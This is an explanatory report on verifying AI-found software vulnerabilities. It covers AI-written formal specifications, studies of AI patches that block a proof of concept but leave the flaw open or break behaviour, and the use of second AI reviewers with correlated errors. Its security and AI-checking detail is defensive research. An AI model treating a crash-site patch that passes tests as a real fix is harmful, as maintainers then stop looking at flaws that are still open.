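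A specification can also depend on an impossible condition. "If a list has fewer than zero numbers, the function never reads past its end" is true of every function, including unsafe ones, because no such list exists. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a similar case in mathematics, where an AI tool had to formalize a deliberately false calculation that starts from 3<sup>x</sup> = 5. The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites a study in which an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well-formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but these examples come from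 other researchers.

Defenders would often want an AI to write a specification for code that may already be faulty. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), using 1,403 short C programs from programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave three models the task description and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. A verification tool then checked the program against the specification. A faithful specification should make an incorrect program fail, but some incorrect programs passed. Some specifications were too weak to expose the bug, and others described what the faulty code did instead of what the task required. More elaborate instructions did not fully solve the problem. An older method, in which a model reasons about the program in ordinary language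 without a formal proof, was better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

The programs averaged only about 33 lines, so the results may not carry over to large libraries. The Anthropic and Theorem project largely avoided this danger by taking its specifications from existing tests. But this works only for rules that already have tests, and most rules about who may see or change what have none.

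People who cannot program may still recognize a wrong rule. Zietsman (2026) planted a bug in a function for aircraft fuel reserves by swapping the 30 minutes that jets need with the 45 minutes that piston aircraft need. Claude reviewed the function five times and declared the swapped values correct each time. A pilot shown the rule in plain English could notice the mistake without reading any code. The experiments were small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to make this point.

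In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, people review a plan of what the software should do, and a checker tests a proof about the code. But someone still has to check that the formal specification matches the plan, and a model that writes both the specification and its English explanation could make the same mistake in each. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* suggests that better tools help, since its team found most of the problems in its verification work only after building a tool to review it. That team had specialists, so its experience doesn't show that a novice could do the same.

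Trying a specification on examples takes less expertise. Someone who knows the rule about pairs can test whether the specification accepts 3 and 6, and can tell that it shouldn't without knowing a formal language. *AfterVibe* (2026) notes that running specifications on examples has caught errors that AI judges missed. According to Tolmach and Klaus, those judges missed a quarter of the failures in one set of AI-written specifications. But somebody still has to think of the right example. If nobody thinks to test whether one customer can open another's invoice, the specification may not forbid this, and a program that allows it can then pass verification.

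## Fixes that pass the tests and may still be wrong

Few patches come with a formal proof, so most maintainers can only use tests to check whether a fix works. An AI-written patch can stop the proof of concept and pass all the project's own tests without removing the vulnerability. Such a patch may be worse than none, because people then mark the finding as fixed and stop looking at it.

### Three conditions for a correct patch

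Wheeler says a correct patch must remove the cause of the vulnerability, add no new vulnerability and keep the intended behavior. Suppose the address-book program copies a name into a 64-byte block without checking its length in two places, once to show the name on the screen and once to print it on a label. The proof of concept, a file containing a 5,000-byte name, crashes the program when it tries to show the name on the screen. All four patches below stop that crash, but only the last one is correct.

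| Patch | Effect |
|---|---|
| Check the length before showing a name on the screen | The cause remains, because printing a label still overruns the block. |
| Reject names over 64 bytes, and save the rejected entries in a log that every user of the computer can read | The overrun is gone, but other users can now read private addresses. |
| Reject names over 32 bytes | The overrun is gone, but 40-byte names that used to work no longer do. |
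| Reject names over 64 bytes when reading the file | The overrun is gone and valid files still work. |

Printing a label would expose the patch that protects only the screen, but somebody has to think of trying it.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program passes 15 or more values (arguments) to a function, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. One part of the compiler used the wrong limit and left the arguments in some of these calls unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program still handled them as a list, so it treated an ordinary value as the list's address and read memory it should not have.

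The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash happened to confirm that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but other functions that read arguments had no such check, so a similar call could still trigger the flaw. The patch also failed when the first argument was itself a list. The check then passed, and the program treated that list as the full set of arguments and calculated a wrong answer without reporting an error.

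### The dispute over 1Password's figures

In August 2026, a new research team at the password-manager company 1Password published figures suggesting that AI patches usually fail. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. They chose flaws that were recent, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training, and whose official fixes changed several files, functions or paths through the code.

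The researchers used nine sets of instructions and three sets of working conditions for each flaw. In some runs the model had one attempt, and in others it could test its work and try again. This produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, and the same two models graded the remaining 6,080.

According to 1Password's summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026, updated in October), 26.0% of the patches were clean fixes. Another 20.1% closed the vulnerability without adding a new one but wrongly changed the program's behavior, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

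More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the flaw let outsiders send text to a component that ran it as code. Both models often tried to fix this by neutralizing certain characters in the text, but an attacker may find harmful text that doesn't use those characters. A sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one that cannot run arbitrary code.

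Trail of Bits replied in September that the 26.0% is a misleading guide to ordinary patching. Two of the nine sets of instructions, covering 22% of the data, told the agent to apply the wrong fix. In another part of the experiment, covering 36% of the data, agents were not allowed to compile or test their patches. The result also depends heavily on which flaws were chosen, since the share of clean fixes ranged from 3% for one flaw to 60% for another.

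The firm then reanalyzed the runs in which agents could test their work and had not been told to apply the wrong fix. Of the 3,067 patches from those runs, 2,634 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking one exploit does not prove the repair is complete, and Wheeler calls the 86% figure far too generous. The mruby patch would have counted as a success by this standard.

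| Figure | Patches it covers | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 26.0% | all 6,080 | vulnerability closed, none added, behavior kept |
| 46.1% | all 6,080 | vulnerability closed, none added |
| 31% | those made with correct guidance only | same as for the 26.0% |
| 86% | 3,067 made with testing allowed and no instruction to apply the wrong fix | supplied exploit blocked |

The 31% comes from 1Password's updated summary, which also gives 15% for patches made with incorrect guidance. Excluding those patches raises the share of clean fixes by only five percentage points, from 26% to 31%. Most of the gap between 26% and 86% must come from the runs without testing and from the much easier definition of success. The instructions also widened the gap, because agents that received an exploit were told to stop once their patch blocked it, and the graders then looked for other ways to reach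 the same flaw.

*Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a critical post by Davi Ottenheimer on the flyingpenguin blog, gives a much higher figure for correct guidance, 65.0%. It is unclear why the numbers differ, but the 31% fits the other results better. If 22% of the patches had a success rate of about 15% and the overall rate was 26%, the rest must have averaged about 29%. The 65.0% may come from a smaller group of runs with especially complete guidance.

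Trail of Bits is right that an average should not depend on how often the researchers chose to give bad advice, but the effect of that advice matters to a defender who cannot check findings. An AI report may identify a real crash but explain it wrongly. If the defender passes that explanation to a patching agent, it may be the kind of guidance that halved the success rate.

The grades are also uncertain. When people reviewed a sample of the patches, the model's grade of its own patch matched theirs in 65.9% of cases. The models agreed with the reviewers 87.7% of the time on the narrower question of whether a patch had fixed the original bug. Trail of Bits found that some grades were too harsh and others too lenient. In about 8% of the verdicts on one program, ActiveMQ, the graders penalized an intended change in behavior. For the Chrome flaw, they accepted many patches that had only moved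 the vulnerability to another part of the code.

The official fix for the Linux flaw also contained an error, a count that was off by one, which the kernel developers corrected in their next change. The graders had only the uncorrected version to compare with, so they noticed the error in just 24 of the 248 AI patches that repeated it. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of all patches that added a new vulnerability from the reported 4.5% to about 8%.

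Ottenheimer accuses 1Password of disinformation, which seems excessive because Mierczuk and colleagues reported the grading errors in their own paper. But the company's summary does not mention the errors, and 1Password advertised the result on its research page as a failure rate for "AI-generated patches" without saying that the flaws were complex. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticizes the paper for claiming that there was very little earlier work and for overlooking AutoPatchBench, Meta's test of AI patching.

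Both companies had something at stake. 1Password was introducing its research team, and Trail of Bits produces AI-written patches with OpenAI, one of which the paper had criticized. In its update, 1Password says it modeled constraints that developers plausibly face, including default settings, limited budgets and mistaken information, but acknowledges that these particular constraints may have limited what the tools could do. It has also published all 6,480 patches so other researchers can regrade them.

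### PatchBench

A month after 1Password's paper, Shen and colleagues released PatchBench, a larger test with stricter grading. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects written in C and C++, the languages in which memory errors are most common. In each task, an AI agent gets the source code, a file that crashes the program, a sanitizer's report of the crash and the tools to build and run the program.

The researchers first looked at an earlier test of 300 known vulnerabilities, where the best agent blocked the supplied proof of concept 97.3% of the time. They compared three agents' patches with the developers' original fixes and found that 25% were nearly the same. This makes the high score hard to interpret, because the models may have memorized those fixes from their training data. The patches could also match because a small flaw may have only one natural fix.

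The agents also tended to patch the place where the program crashed. A crash report lists the functions that were running at the time, and 81% of the best agent's patches changed one of them. The developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the listed functions, but in 64% of those cases the agent still changed a listed function and blocked the proof of concept.

PatchBench makes both shortcuts harder. Shen and colleagues prepared the tasks as follows.

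1. They chose flaws that the developers had fixed outside the functions listed in the crash report.
2. They moved each flaw into the newest version of the program that could still contain it.
3. They rewrote the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and rearranging loops, so that the original fix no longer fitted.
4. They examined each official fix by hand, discarded the tasks where it missed the cause, and removed unrelated changes from the others. This gave them a reference patch for every task.

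After these changes, almost none of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' fixes.

The researchers checked whether a patch removes the cause by fuzzing the vulnerable program for 20 minutes to collect other inputs that trigger the same flaw. One of their two fuzzers typically found 33 such inputs per task. They checked behavior by comparing the outputs of the agent's version and the reference version on harmless inputs. The agent's version also had to pass the project's own tests and run the harmless inputs without a new memory error.

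| Agent | Blocks the supplied input | Blocks the related inputs too | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, a specialized patching system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

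The best agent blocked the supplied input in 207 tasks but produced a patch that passed every check in only 126. A defender who accepted its patches whenever the crash disappeared would have been wrong about two times in five. Every agent failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks (31%). Raising the spending limit from $5 to $15 per task increased the best agent's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and raising it to $25 added nothing.

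Of the best agent's 81 wrong patches, 41 added a check near the crash that was too narrow to stop other inputs from reaching the same flaw. Other patches stopped the crash by removing part of the program. In nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, one agent removed a feature that users needed by deleting the entire block of code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

PatchBench's results probably understate how well agents patch typical flaws, because the researchers deliberately chose flaws whose cause is far from the crash and ran every model at a medium reasoning setting. But a manual review found that 7.1% of the best agent's accepted patches left part of the cause in place. Rejecting those patches would reduce its score from 59% to about 55%.

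Shen and colleagues checked whether comparing outputs with a reference version rejects correct patches that solve the problem in a different way. They read the best agent's 18 patches that failed only this comparison, and all 18 were wrong.

### Wrong patches that pass every automatic check

Team Atlanta, a research group at Georgia Tech, relied more heavily on human judgment. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports the team's test of ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes. The flaws behind the crashes came from a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, in which AI systems competed to find and repair vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in open-source software.

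Each agent had up to three attempts per crash. After each attempt, an automatic check built the program, ran the project's tests, replayed the crashing input and returned any error messages to the agent. The researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly (71%), and the weakest fixed about 36 (57%).

Even for the best agents, about 20% of the patches that passed all the automatic checks were wrong, and for the weakest about 40% were. A defender who cannot read code sees only whether the checks pass, so these shares are close to what they most need to know. The best agents may have done better here than on PatchBench because the flaws were more varied and the researchers had not picked them for being hard to fix.

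The reviewers found 145 wrong patches that had passed the tests. The most common fault, noted 55 times, was changing or breaking normal behavior. For example, several agents wrote patches that correctly checked for a missing value but then exited the function early, skipping work the program still had to do. In 38 cases the patch dealt with the symptom instead of the cause, and in 28 it added a check that was too weak.

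In a task based on Wireshark, the program relied on a length stated in the network packet, much like the length field in the address-book program. Many agents wrote patches that still relied on that length.

Agents are getting better at fixing flaws correctly. In 2025 an earlier version of Claude Code correctly fixed 33 of the same 63 flaws (52%), and about 38% of its patches that passed the tests were wrong. Team Atlanta tested the newer agents in February 2026, and newer models have come out since, so today's error rates are probably lower.

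Team Atlanta also had a model choose among passing patches from several agents. With three candidates, the chosen patches were on average at least as good as those of the best single agent. Comparing the patches can show which one is needlessly complicated or deals only with the crash. But choosing among them cannot help if all three are wrong.

### Is judging a patch as hard as writing one?

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that AI patches for complex vulnerabilities may be a poor use of maintainers' time. To be confident in a patch, a reviewer has to know every way of reaching the flaw and what the code is supposed to do. Someone who knows this, they say, could usually have written a good patch already. Checking an AI patch would then save little work over writing one, whereas checking a flaw with a proof of concept does save work. If most AI patches are wrong, reviewers will also spend most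 of their time rejecting them.

Suppose a maintainer needs four hours to understand a complex flaw and one hour to write the fix, or five hours in all. With an AI patch, the maintainer still needs the four hours, plus half an hour to read the patch and another hour to write a fix if the patch is wrong. The average is about 4.9 hours if 59% of patches are correct, and about 5.2 hours if only 26% are. The AI patch makes little difference because most of the time goes into understanding the flaw. Generating the patch is cheap by comparison, with 1Password paying $2.11 to $2.81 per attempt, including automatic validation.

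The argument is therefore fairly strong for complex flaws if the maintainer has to be certain. It is weaker if the flaw is simple or if tests can replace some of the maintainer's understanding.

#### Cheap partial checks

Tests can reject many bad patches before anyone reads them. In PatchBench, the related crashing inputs exposed 33 of the best agent's 81 wrong patches. Discarding those 33 raised the share of patches that passed every check from 61% to 72%. Finding the inputs took 20 minutes of computer time per flaw, and nobody had to understand the flaw to run them.

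The researchers used their reference version to remove inputs that crash the program for some other reason, but a maintainer with a new flaw has no such version. They suggest comparing the program's outputs before and after the patch instead. This can reveal that a feature has disappeared, but a correct patch may also be meant to change some outputs, so somebody has to decide which changes are right.

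Trail of Bits has published instructions that lead an AI agent through similar checks. The agent must write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, because a test that passes on both does not show that anything was fixed. It must then try at least one other way of reaching the same flaw and look for damage to nearby functions. If the program does not build, the agent must treat the result as inconclusive. For the address-book program, these steps could lead the agent to print a label as well as open the file on the screen. Trail of Bits did not use the instructions for the patches it has reported on, so those patches give no evidence of how much the instructions help.

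Anthropic told 1Password that people should verify patches by running the code instead of only reading it. It also said that, with current models, experts who know the software should remain the final reviewers. This is a problem for projects without such experts, though better tests would leave an outside reviewer with fewer bad patches to read.

#### Small patches

Many vulnerabilities need only a change to one line or a few neighboring lines, and Wheeler says AI can be especially good at these fixes once it knows what to fix. Short patches are also quicker to review. A programmer who sees a new line rejecting names over 64 bytes can compare that limit with the size of the block in a minute or two, and then only has to check whether other code has the same mistake.

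Even so, small patches often fail. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) covers 20 recent vulnerabilities in Python software, most with compact fixes. GPT-5.5, the best of five models, succeeded in half of its 60 runs, and in 60% of the runs where it received the full public description of the flaw. The test probably understates what the models can do, because they had only 20 turns and could not run ordinary commands. GPT-5.5 often gave up without changing anything, which a defender can at least see.

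A more dangerous failure happened in JupyterHub, which lets groups of people share programming notebooks. A security check that should stop other websites from sending requests in a user's name had two exceptions, and only one caused the vulnerability. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, found the right file but removed the wrong exception, and its fix passed all the project's existing tests. Those tests did not cover the vulnerable exception, so nothing indicated that the flaw was still there.

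Tests can also reject correct patches. Five of the study's hidden security tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the developers' own. Correcting those tests raised the models' scores by three to seven percentage points.

#### Patches written by people

None of these failure rates shows whether a maintainer would do better without AI, because people also write faulty patches. Trail of Bits examined the first fixes that its clients submitted for 2,265 vulnerabilities. The clients' developers maintained the software, had detailed reports from the firm's engineers and knew that the engineers would review their work, but 283 of the fixes (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem. The real share may be higher, because clients sometimes corrected a mistake after an informal conversation, before the formal review.

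This is well below the error rates in PatchBench, but the two are hard to compare. Shen and colleagues chose flaws that are hard to trace, whereas Trail of Bits counted whatever flaws its engineers had found. The firm also checked whether a fix resolved the reported issue, which is a narrower test than comparing a program's outputs on many harmless inputs. A fair comparison would have people and agents fix the same flaws under the same conditions.

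Agents may do better when specialists direct them. In Patch the Planet, a project run with OpenAI, agents write patches for open-source software and Trail of Bits engineers check them before submitting them. By mid-September 2026, maintainers had decided on 186 submissions and accepted 126. They accepted 91 of those with no visible change to the security fix, but 33 needed a repair or wider coverage even after the engineers' review. Most of the remaining 60 had been replaced by other work, and maintainers explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds.

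Trail of Bits then searched about 33,500 later changes to these projects for signs of problems caused by its patches. It found at least ten functional bugs, four problems with building, testing or releasing the software, and one slowdown, but no exploitable vulnerability. This is encouraging, although the firm was judging its own work and could find only problems that somebody had noticed and fixed.

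One of the submissions that maintainers rejected was the patch 1Password's paper had criticized, which was meant to fix a memory error in the web server freenginx. The program could delete a piece of code before using it. The agent's patch kept the code for longer but missed one of the three places where the error could occur. It also introduced a crash if a request timed out before the code had run. The maintainer's separate fix covered all three places but had the same problem. To catch the crash, a reviewer would have had to look beyond the reported bug to what happens when a request ends early.

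## Using a second AI to check the first

A defender who cannot judge a finding can have another AI check it. Many scanning systems already do this automatically. One model proposes possible flaws, others try to refute them, and another tries to demonstrate the ones that remain. This is cheap and requires no security training. However, the second AI may repeat the first one's mistakes or reject real vulnerabilities.

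### How MDASH divides the work

Microsoft's MDASH, which did very well in the company's tests on known flaws, works this way. Microsoft describes five stages.

1. Prepare: the system indexes the code and works out where an attacker could send data into it.
2. Scan: auditor agents look for flaws and write down each suspicion with their evidence.
3. Validate: debater agents argue for and against each suspected flaw.
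4. Remove duplicates: the system merges findings that describe the same flaw.
5. Prove: agents build an input that should trigger the flaw and run it, where the type of flaw allows this.

MDASH has more than 100 specialized agents with narrow instructions. In Microsoft's interview *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, who leads the company's research on such systems, explains that a model told to look for everything at once gets distracted. A general-purpose agent still catches more than half of the bugs, though these tend to be shallow.

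In the debate, one agent plays the software's developer and another plays an exploit writer. For the address-book program, the "developer" might point out that an earlier function rejects long names, and the "exploit writer" would have to find a way around that function. The agents then vote. If they disagree, MDASH marks the finding as less certain and spends more effort on it in the later stages. The debate is meant for the rest of the system, so it does not show whether such arguments would help a person decide.

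MDASH also uses several models, including a large one for difficult reasoning, a smaller one to debate many findings cheaply, and a second large one as an independent check. Microsoft considers a finding more credible if the debater cannot refute it. But the mix of models may be less varied in practice, since Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* describes a single model that handles up to 90% of MDASH's tasks.

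The debate can also reject real flaws, as it did with ten that MDASH found in one test. In one case Microsoft describes, an auditor correctly suspected that a program used memory after releasing it, but its report was too vague, saying only that some cleanup code might release the memory. The validation stage found no path through the code where this happened and rejected the finding. When Microsoft tried the case again with newer models, GPT-5.5 identified the line that releases the memory, which gave the debaters something specific to check.

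A confident report can mislead a second AI into accepting a false finding. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that an AI judge may be biased by the report it reads and may have trouble recognizing invented claims. The paper's system therefore has an agent try to run an exploit, and lists whatever it could not confirm.

### False alarms removed and real flaws lost

The best evidence for using a second AI comes from research on conventional code-analysis tools, which raise so many false alarms that developers often stop reading the alarms. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 alarms about the Chinese company Tencent's advertising software. Employees had judged 328 false and 105 real. People took 10 to 20 minutes to check each alarm, while the AI techniques took less than two minutes and cost at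 most 12 cents.

The best technique, LLM4PFA, combines a model with conventional analysis. The analysis lists the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, and the model reads the code to judge whether they can all hold at once.

| Model used with LLM4PFA | False alarms removed | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 25% (about 26 of 105) |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% (about 22) |
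| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% (about 15) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% (about 13) |

With GPT-4o, the share of alarms that were real rose from 24% to 93%. Someone who saw only the shorter list would see this improvement but not the 26 missing bugs. Du and colleagues suggest that the version with DeepSeek-R1 could replace at least one round of manual review without reducing reliability. This seems optimistic for a filter that loses one real bug in seven. Tencent's staff might still catch some of those bugs, because a second person reviews every alarm that the first reviewer calls false, but a defender who cannot read code has no such safeguard.

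A filter can look accurate and still be useless. LineVul, an older model in the same study, labeled every alarm false. It was right 76% of the time but discarded all 105 real bugs.

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three agent systems, each with three models. The main test used 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. Conventional tools had flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs as vulnerable. The best combination, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 22% of the vulnerable programs it finished checking (314 of 1,411).

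The losses depended heavily on the type of flaw. The agent dismissed only about 1% of the flaws that let an attacker slip commands into a database query, but 85% of those involving weak hashing, the use of outdated methods to compute a fingerprint of data. The agent can check a database flaw by following the attacker's text through the code, but to check weak hashing it has to know which methods experts consider unsafe and judge whether that matters in the code at hand. It sometimes dismissed weak hashing as only poor practice.

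Xiong and Zhang also sampled 50 alarms from real Java projects; 31 were false and 19 were real. Not every run finished, so the totals differ slightly.

| Agent and model | False alarms removed | Real flaws discarded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Aider with Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

A defender who chose the filter that removed the most false alarms would lose two thirds of the real flaws. The samples are small, but they show why a vendor's figure for false alarms removed means little unless defenders also know how many real flaws the filter discarded.

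The results were much better on 50 alarms from C and C++ projects whose developers fixed the flaws only after the model's training ended. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false alarms and discarded one of 28 real flaws. Much of its success came from opening other files to see how the suspicious code was used. The same model without the agent system removed only eight of the false alarms, even when given all the files the agent had opened. The models in both studies are now old, so current ones probably miss fewer false alarms and discard fewer real flaws.

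Some real flaws are lost because of the way a system groups its findings. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a web scanner that combined 91 detections into about 30 alerts. A model that rejects an alert containing one false detection and two real ones loses both real ones. They instead sent each web request again separately and had the model judge each response. With this change and more detailed instructions, the system caught 62% of the flaws in the test, compared with 52% at the best setting for grouped alerts, and removed slightly more false alarms. The test used two deliberately vulnerable practice websites, but a defender can ask any vendor whether its filter judges findings one at a time.

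### When both reviewers are wrong

Suppose two AIs search the same program, and the defender keeps everything that either one finds. A flaw then escapes only if both miss it. If the first misses a share a of the flaws and the second misses a share b, then

probability that both miss = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b)).

Here r is the correlation between the reviewers' misses. It is 0 if one reviewer missing a flaw doesn't affect the chance that the other misses it, and 1 if they miss exactly the same flaws. The first term, ab, is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the reviewers' similar weaknesses.

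If two AI reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, the share that both miss depends on r, the correlation between their misses. Both miss 4% when r = 0 and 12% when r = 0.5. In a program with 1,000 flaws, the first reviewer would miss 200, and the second would find 160 of those if r were 0 but only 80 if r were 0.5.

The calculation changes if the second AI only filters what the first one reports, as MDASH's debaters do. The system then loses a real flaw if either AI gets it wrong. If the two AIs miss shares a and b of the real flaws, the system loses a + b minus the share that both miss.

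| Use of the second AI | Flaws lost if r = 0 | Flaws lost if r = 0.5 | Flaws lost if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches again, and the defender keeps what either finds | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Filters, and the defender keeps only what both accept | 36% | 28% | 20% |

A second AI used as a filter can only remove reports, so the two AIs together miss at least as many real flaws as the first alone. If the second AI tends to make the same errors as the first, it discards fewer real flaws but lets more false alarms through. If each AI accepts 20% of false alarms, both accept 4% when their errors are independent and 12% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

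Correlation between the two AIs' errors also affects how much their agreement should raise a defender's confidence. Suppose a finding reported by the first AI has a 50% chance of being real. If the second AI also accepts it, the chance rises to 80% when their errors are independent, but only to 60% when r = 0.5.

### How similar the errors are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models tended to make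 more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement among models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not show which one.

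The studies show that models share misconceptions, but a defender cannot use the 60% and the 87% as values of r. Those percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r depends on how often both are wrong. If the question is only whether a piece of code is vulnerable, two wrong reviewers always give the same answer, whatever the value of r.

Voting has a similar weakness in vulnerability detection. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) combined ten fairly small models and counted code as vulnerable only if at least six agreed. This reduced false positives, but most of the models found more vulnerabilities alone than the group did. In one case, only two of the ten models recognized a real flaw in how a program checked its input, so the group missed it.

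AI reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for flaws using AI agents, many of them instructed to disprove what the others had found. Early on, ten reviewing agents all confirmed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They believed an attacker could learn about a secret message by sending altered versions of it and watching how the program responded. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three tests. The responses that should have differed were identical, so an attacker could learn nothing from them. All ten reviewers had made the same wrong assumption about the recovered key. If their errors had been independent, and each reviewer was wrong half the time, all ten would have been wrong in only about one case in 1,000.

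The agents were also unanimous in rejecting a real flaw in lcms2, a library that handles colors in images. They argued that triggering it required a file of at least 174 MB, which no attacker could plausibly deliver. Agarwal then had another agent look for a smaller file. It found one of 4.8 KB, and the flaw received a CVE identifier.

Agarwal also used a model from a different company as a final critic. It accounted for only about 3% of all rejections. In one project, though, it found errors in three of 19 fixes that Claude-based agents had approved, and three bugs the agents had missed. One person ran the whole campaign and changed the method along the way, so these figures are only a rough measure of what the second model added.

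### A controlled test of a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this more systematically. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash then reviewed the work under several conditions, producing 900 reviews. A program counted how many planted errors each review found.

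One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (57%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). Using a second model clearly helped here, but perhaps only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces that allowed a fair comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and one review from each model found 82. That difference could be due to chance.

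A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a single review by Claude in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed Claude's work no better than Claude did in the session where it had written it. Asking Claude to review the work again in that session was worse than asking it in a new one.

The mixed pair also gives a rough value for r. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65, which makes r about 0.3. The value could easily be different for security flaws, since only a third of the material was code and few of the planted errors were security flaws. Claude's results also varied a lot. Its three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and this comparison uses the best run.

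A second model can add false alarms. The GPT and Gemini reviews contained 1,995 reports that matched no planted error. Of these, 136 seem to be claims that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because the reviewer's training data did not include it. A defender who uses an older model to check a newer one may see many such claims.

### Comparing code with itself

A reviewer that receives only the code can notice when one part contradicts another. One of the critical flaws MDASH found was in the Windows service that sets up encrypted connections. The program copied a record that pointed to a block of memory, then later tried to release that block twice, once for each copy. According to Microsoft, the strongest evidence was another place in the same code where the programmers had handled the same kind of copy correctly.

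Suppose an address-book program consistently lets everyone in a company read every entry. It might be a staff directory working as planned, or it might be leaking private addresses. A reviewer can't tell which from the code alone, because the code doesn't show what the program's owners want. Adding ten more reviewers wouldn't help, since they would all lack the same information.

Some rules apply to nearly all software, so nobody has to tell a model about them. For example, no programmer wants a long name to overwrite neighboring memory. Models also learn many published rules in training, and a second model may catch violations that the first missed. Zietsman had four AI tools each review five faulty functions five times. Gemini always caught the swapped fuel reserves that Claude had missed, but the tools from OpenAI and Amazon never did. In all 20 reviews, the four tools missed a violation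 of a medical records rule that forbids recording the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, as the patient's main diagnosis. Tests written from the rules caught all five faults, although Zietsman wrote them knowing where the faults were.

The same experiments show how much a written rule helps. In an earlier round, comments in the code had accidentally stated the correct rules, so Claude could compare each function with its comment. Zietsman removed the comments to find out which rules the model had already learned. A company's private rules about who may approve a payment are not in any model's training data, so an AI can check code against them only if somebody supplies them. Even then it may struggle, since flaws that violate a formal specification are, according to Taesoo Kim, among those that AI systems still have difficulty with.

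### What kind of independence to look for

A second AI helps a defender most when it collects evidence the first one did not have. Usually this means running the program, as the agent that refuted ten others about OpenSSL did. By contrast, the models that discarded real problems in the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde were told to decide from the source code alone. Running a test is not always enough, though. One test program in Agarwal's campaign was supposed to detect a leak in an encryption library but detected its own calculation instead, and so confirmed a flaw by mistake. The second AI should therefore write its own test, or at least show that the first one's test does not report a flaw when run on a version without it.

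The second AI should also form its opinion before it reads the first one's argument. It still needs to know where the suspected flaw is and what an attacker could supposedly do, since MDASH's debaters rejected a real flaw when the report was too vague. The defender can give it those details and leave out the severity rating, the argument and any earlier votes. The second AI should also get any project documentation on what users may do and what the software guarantees them.

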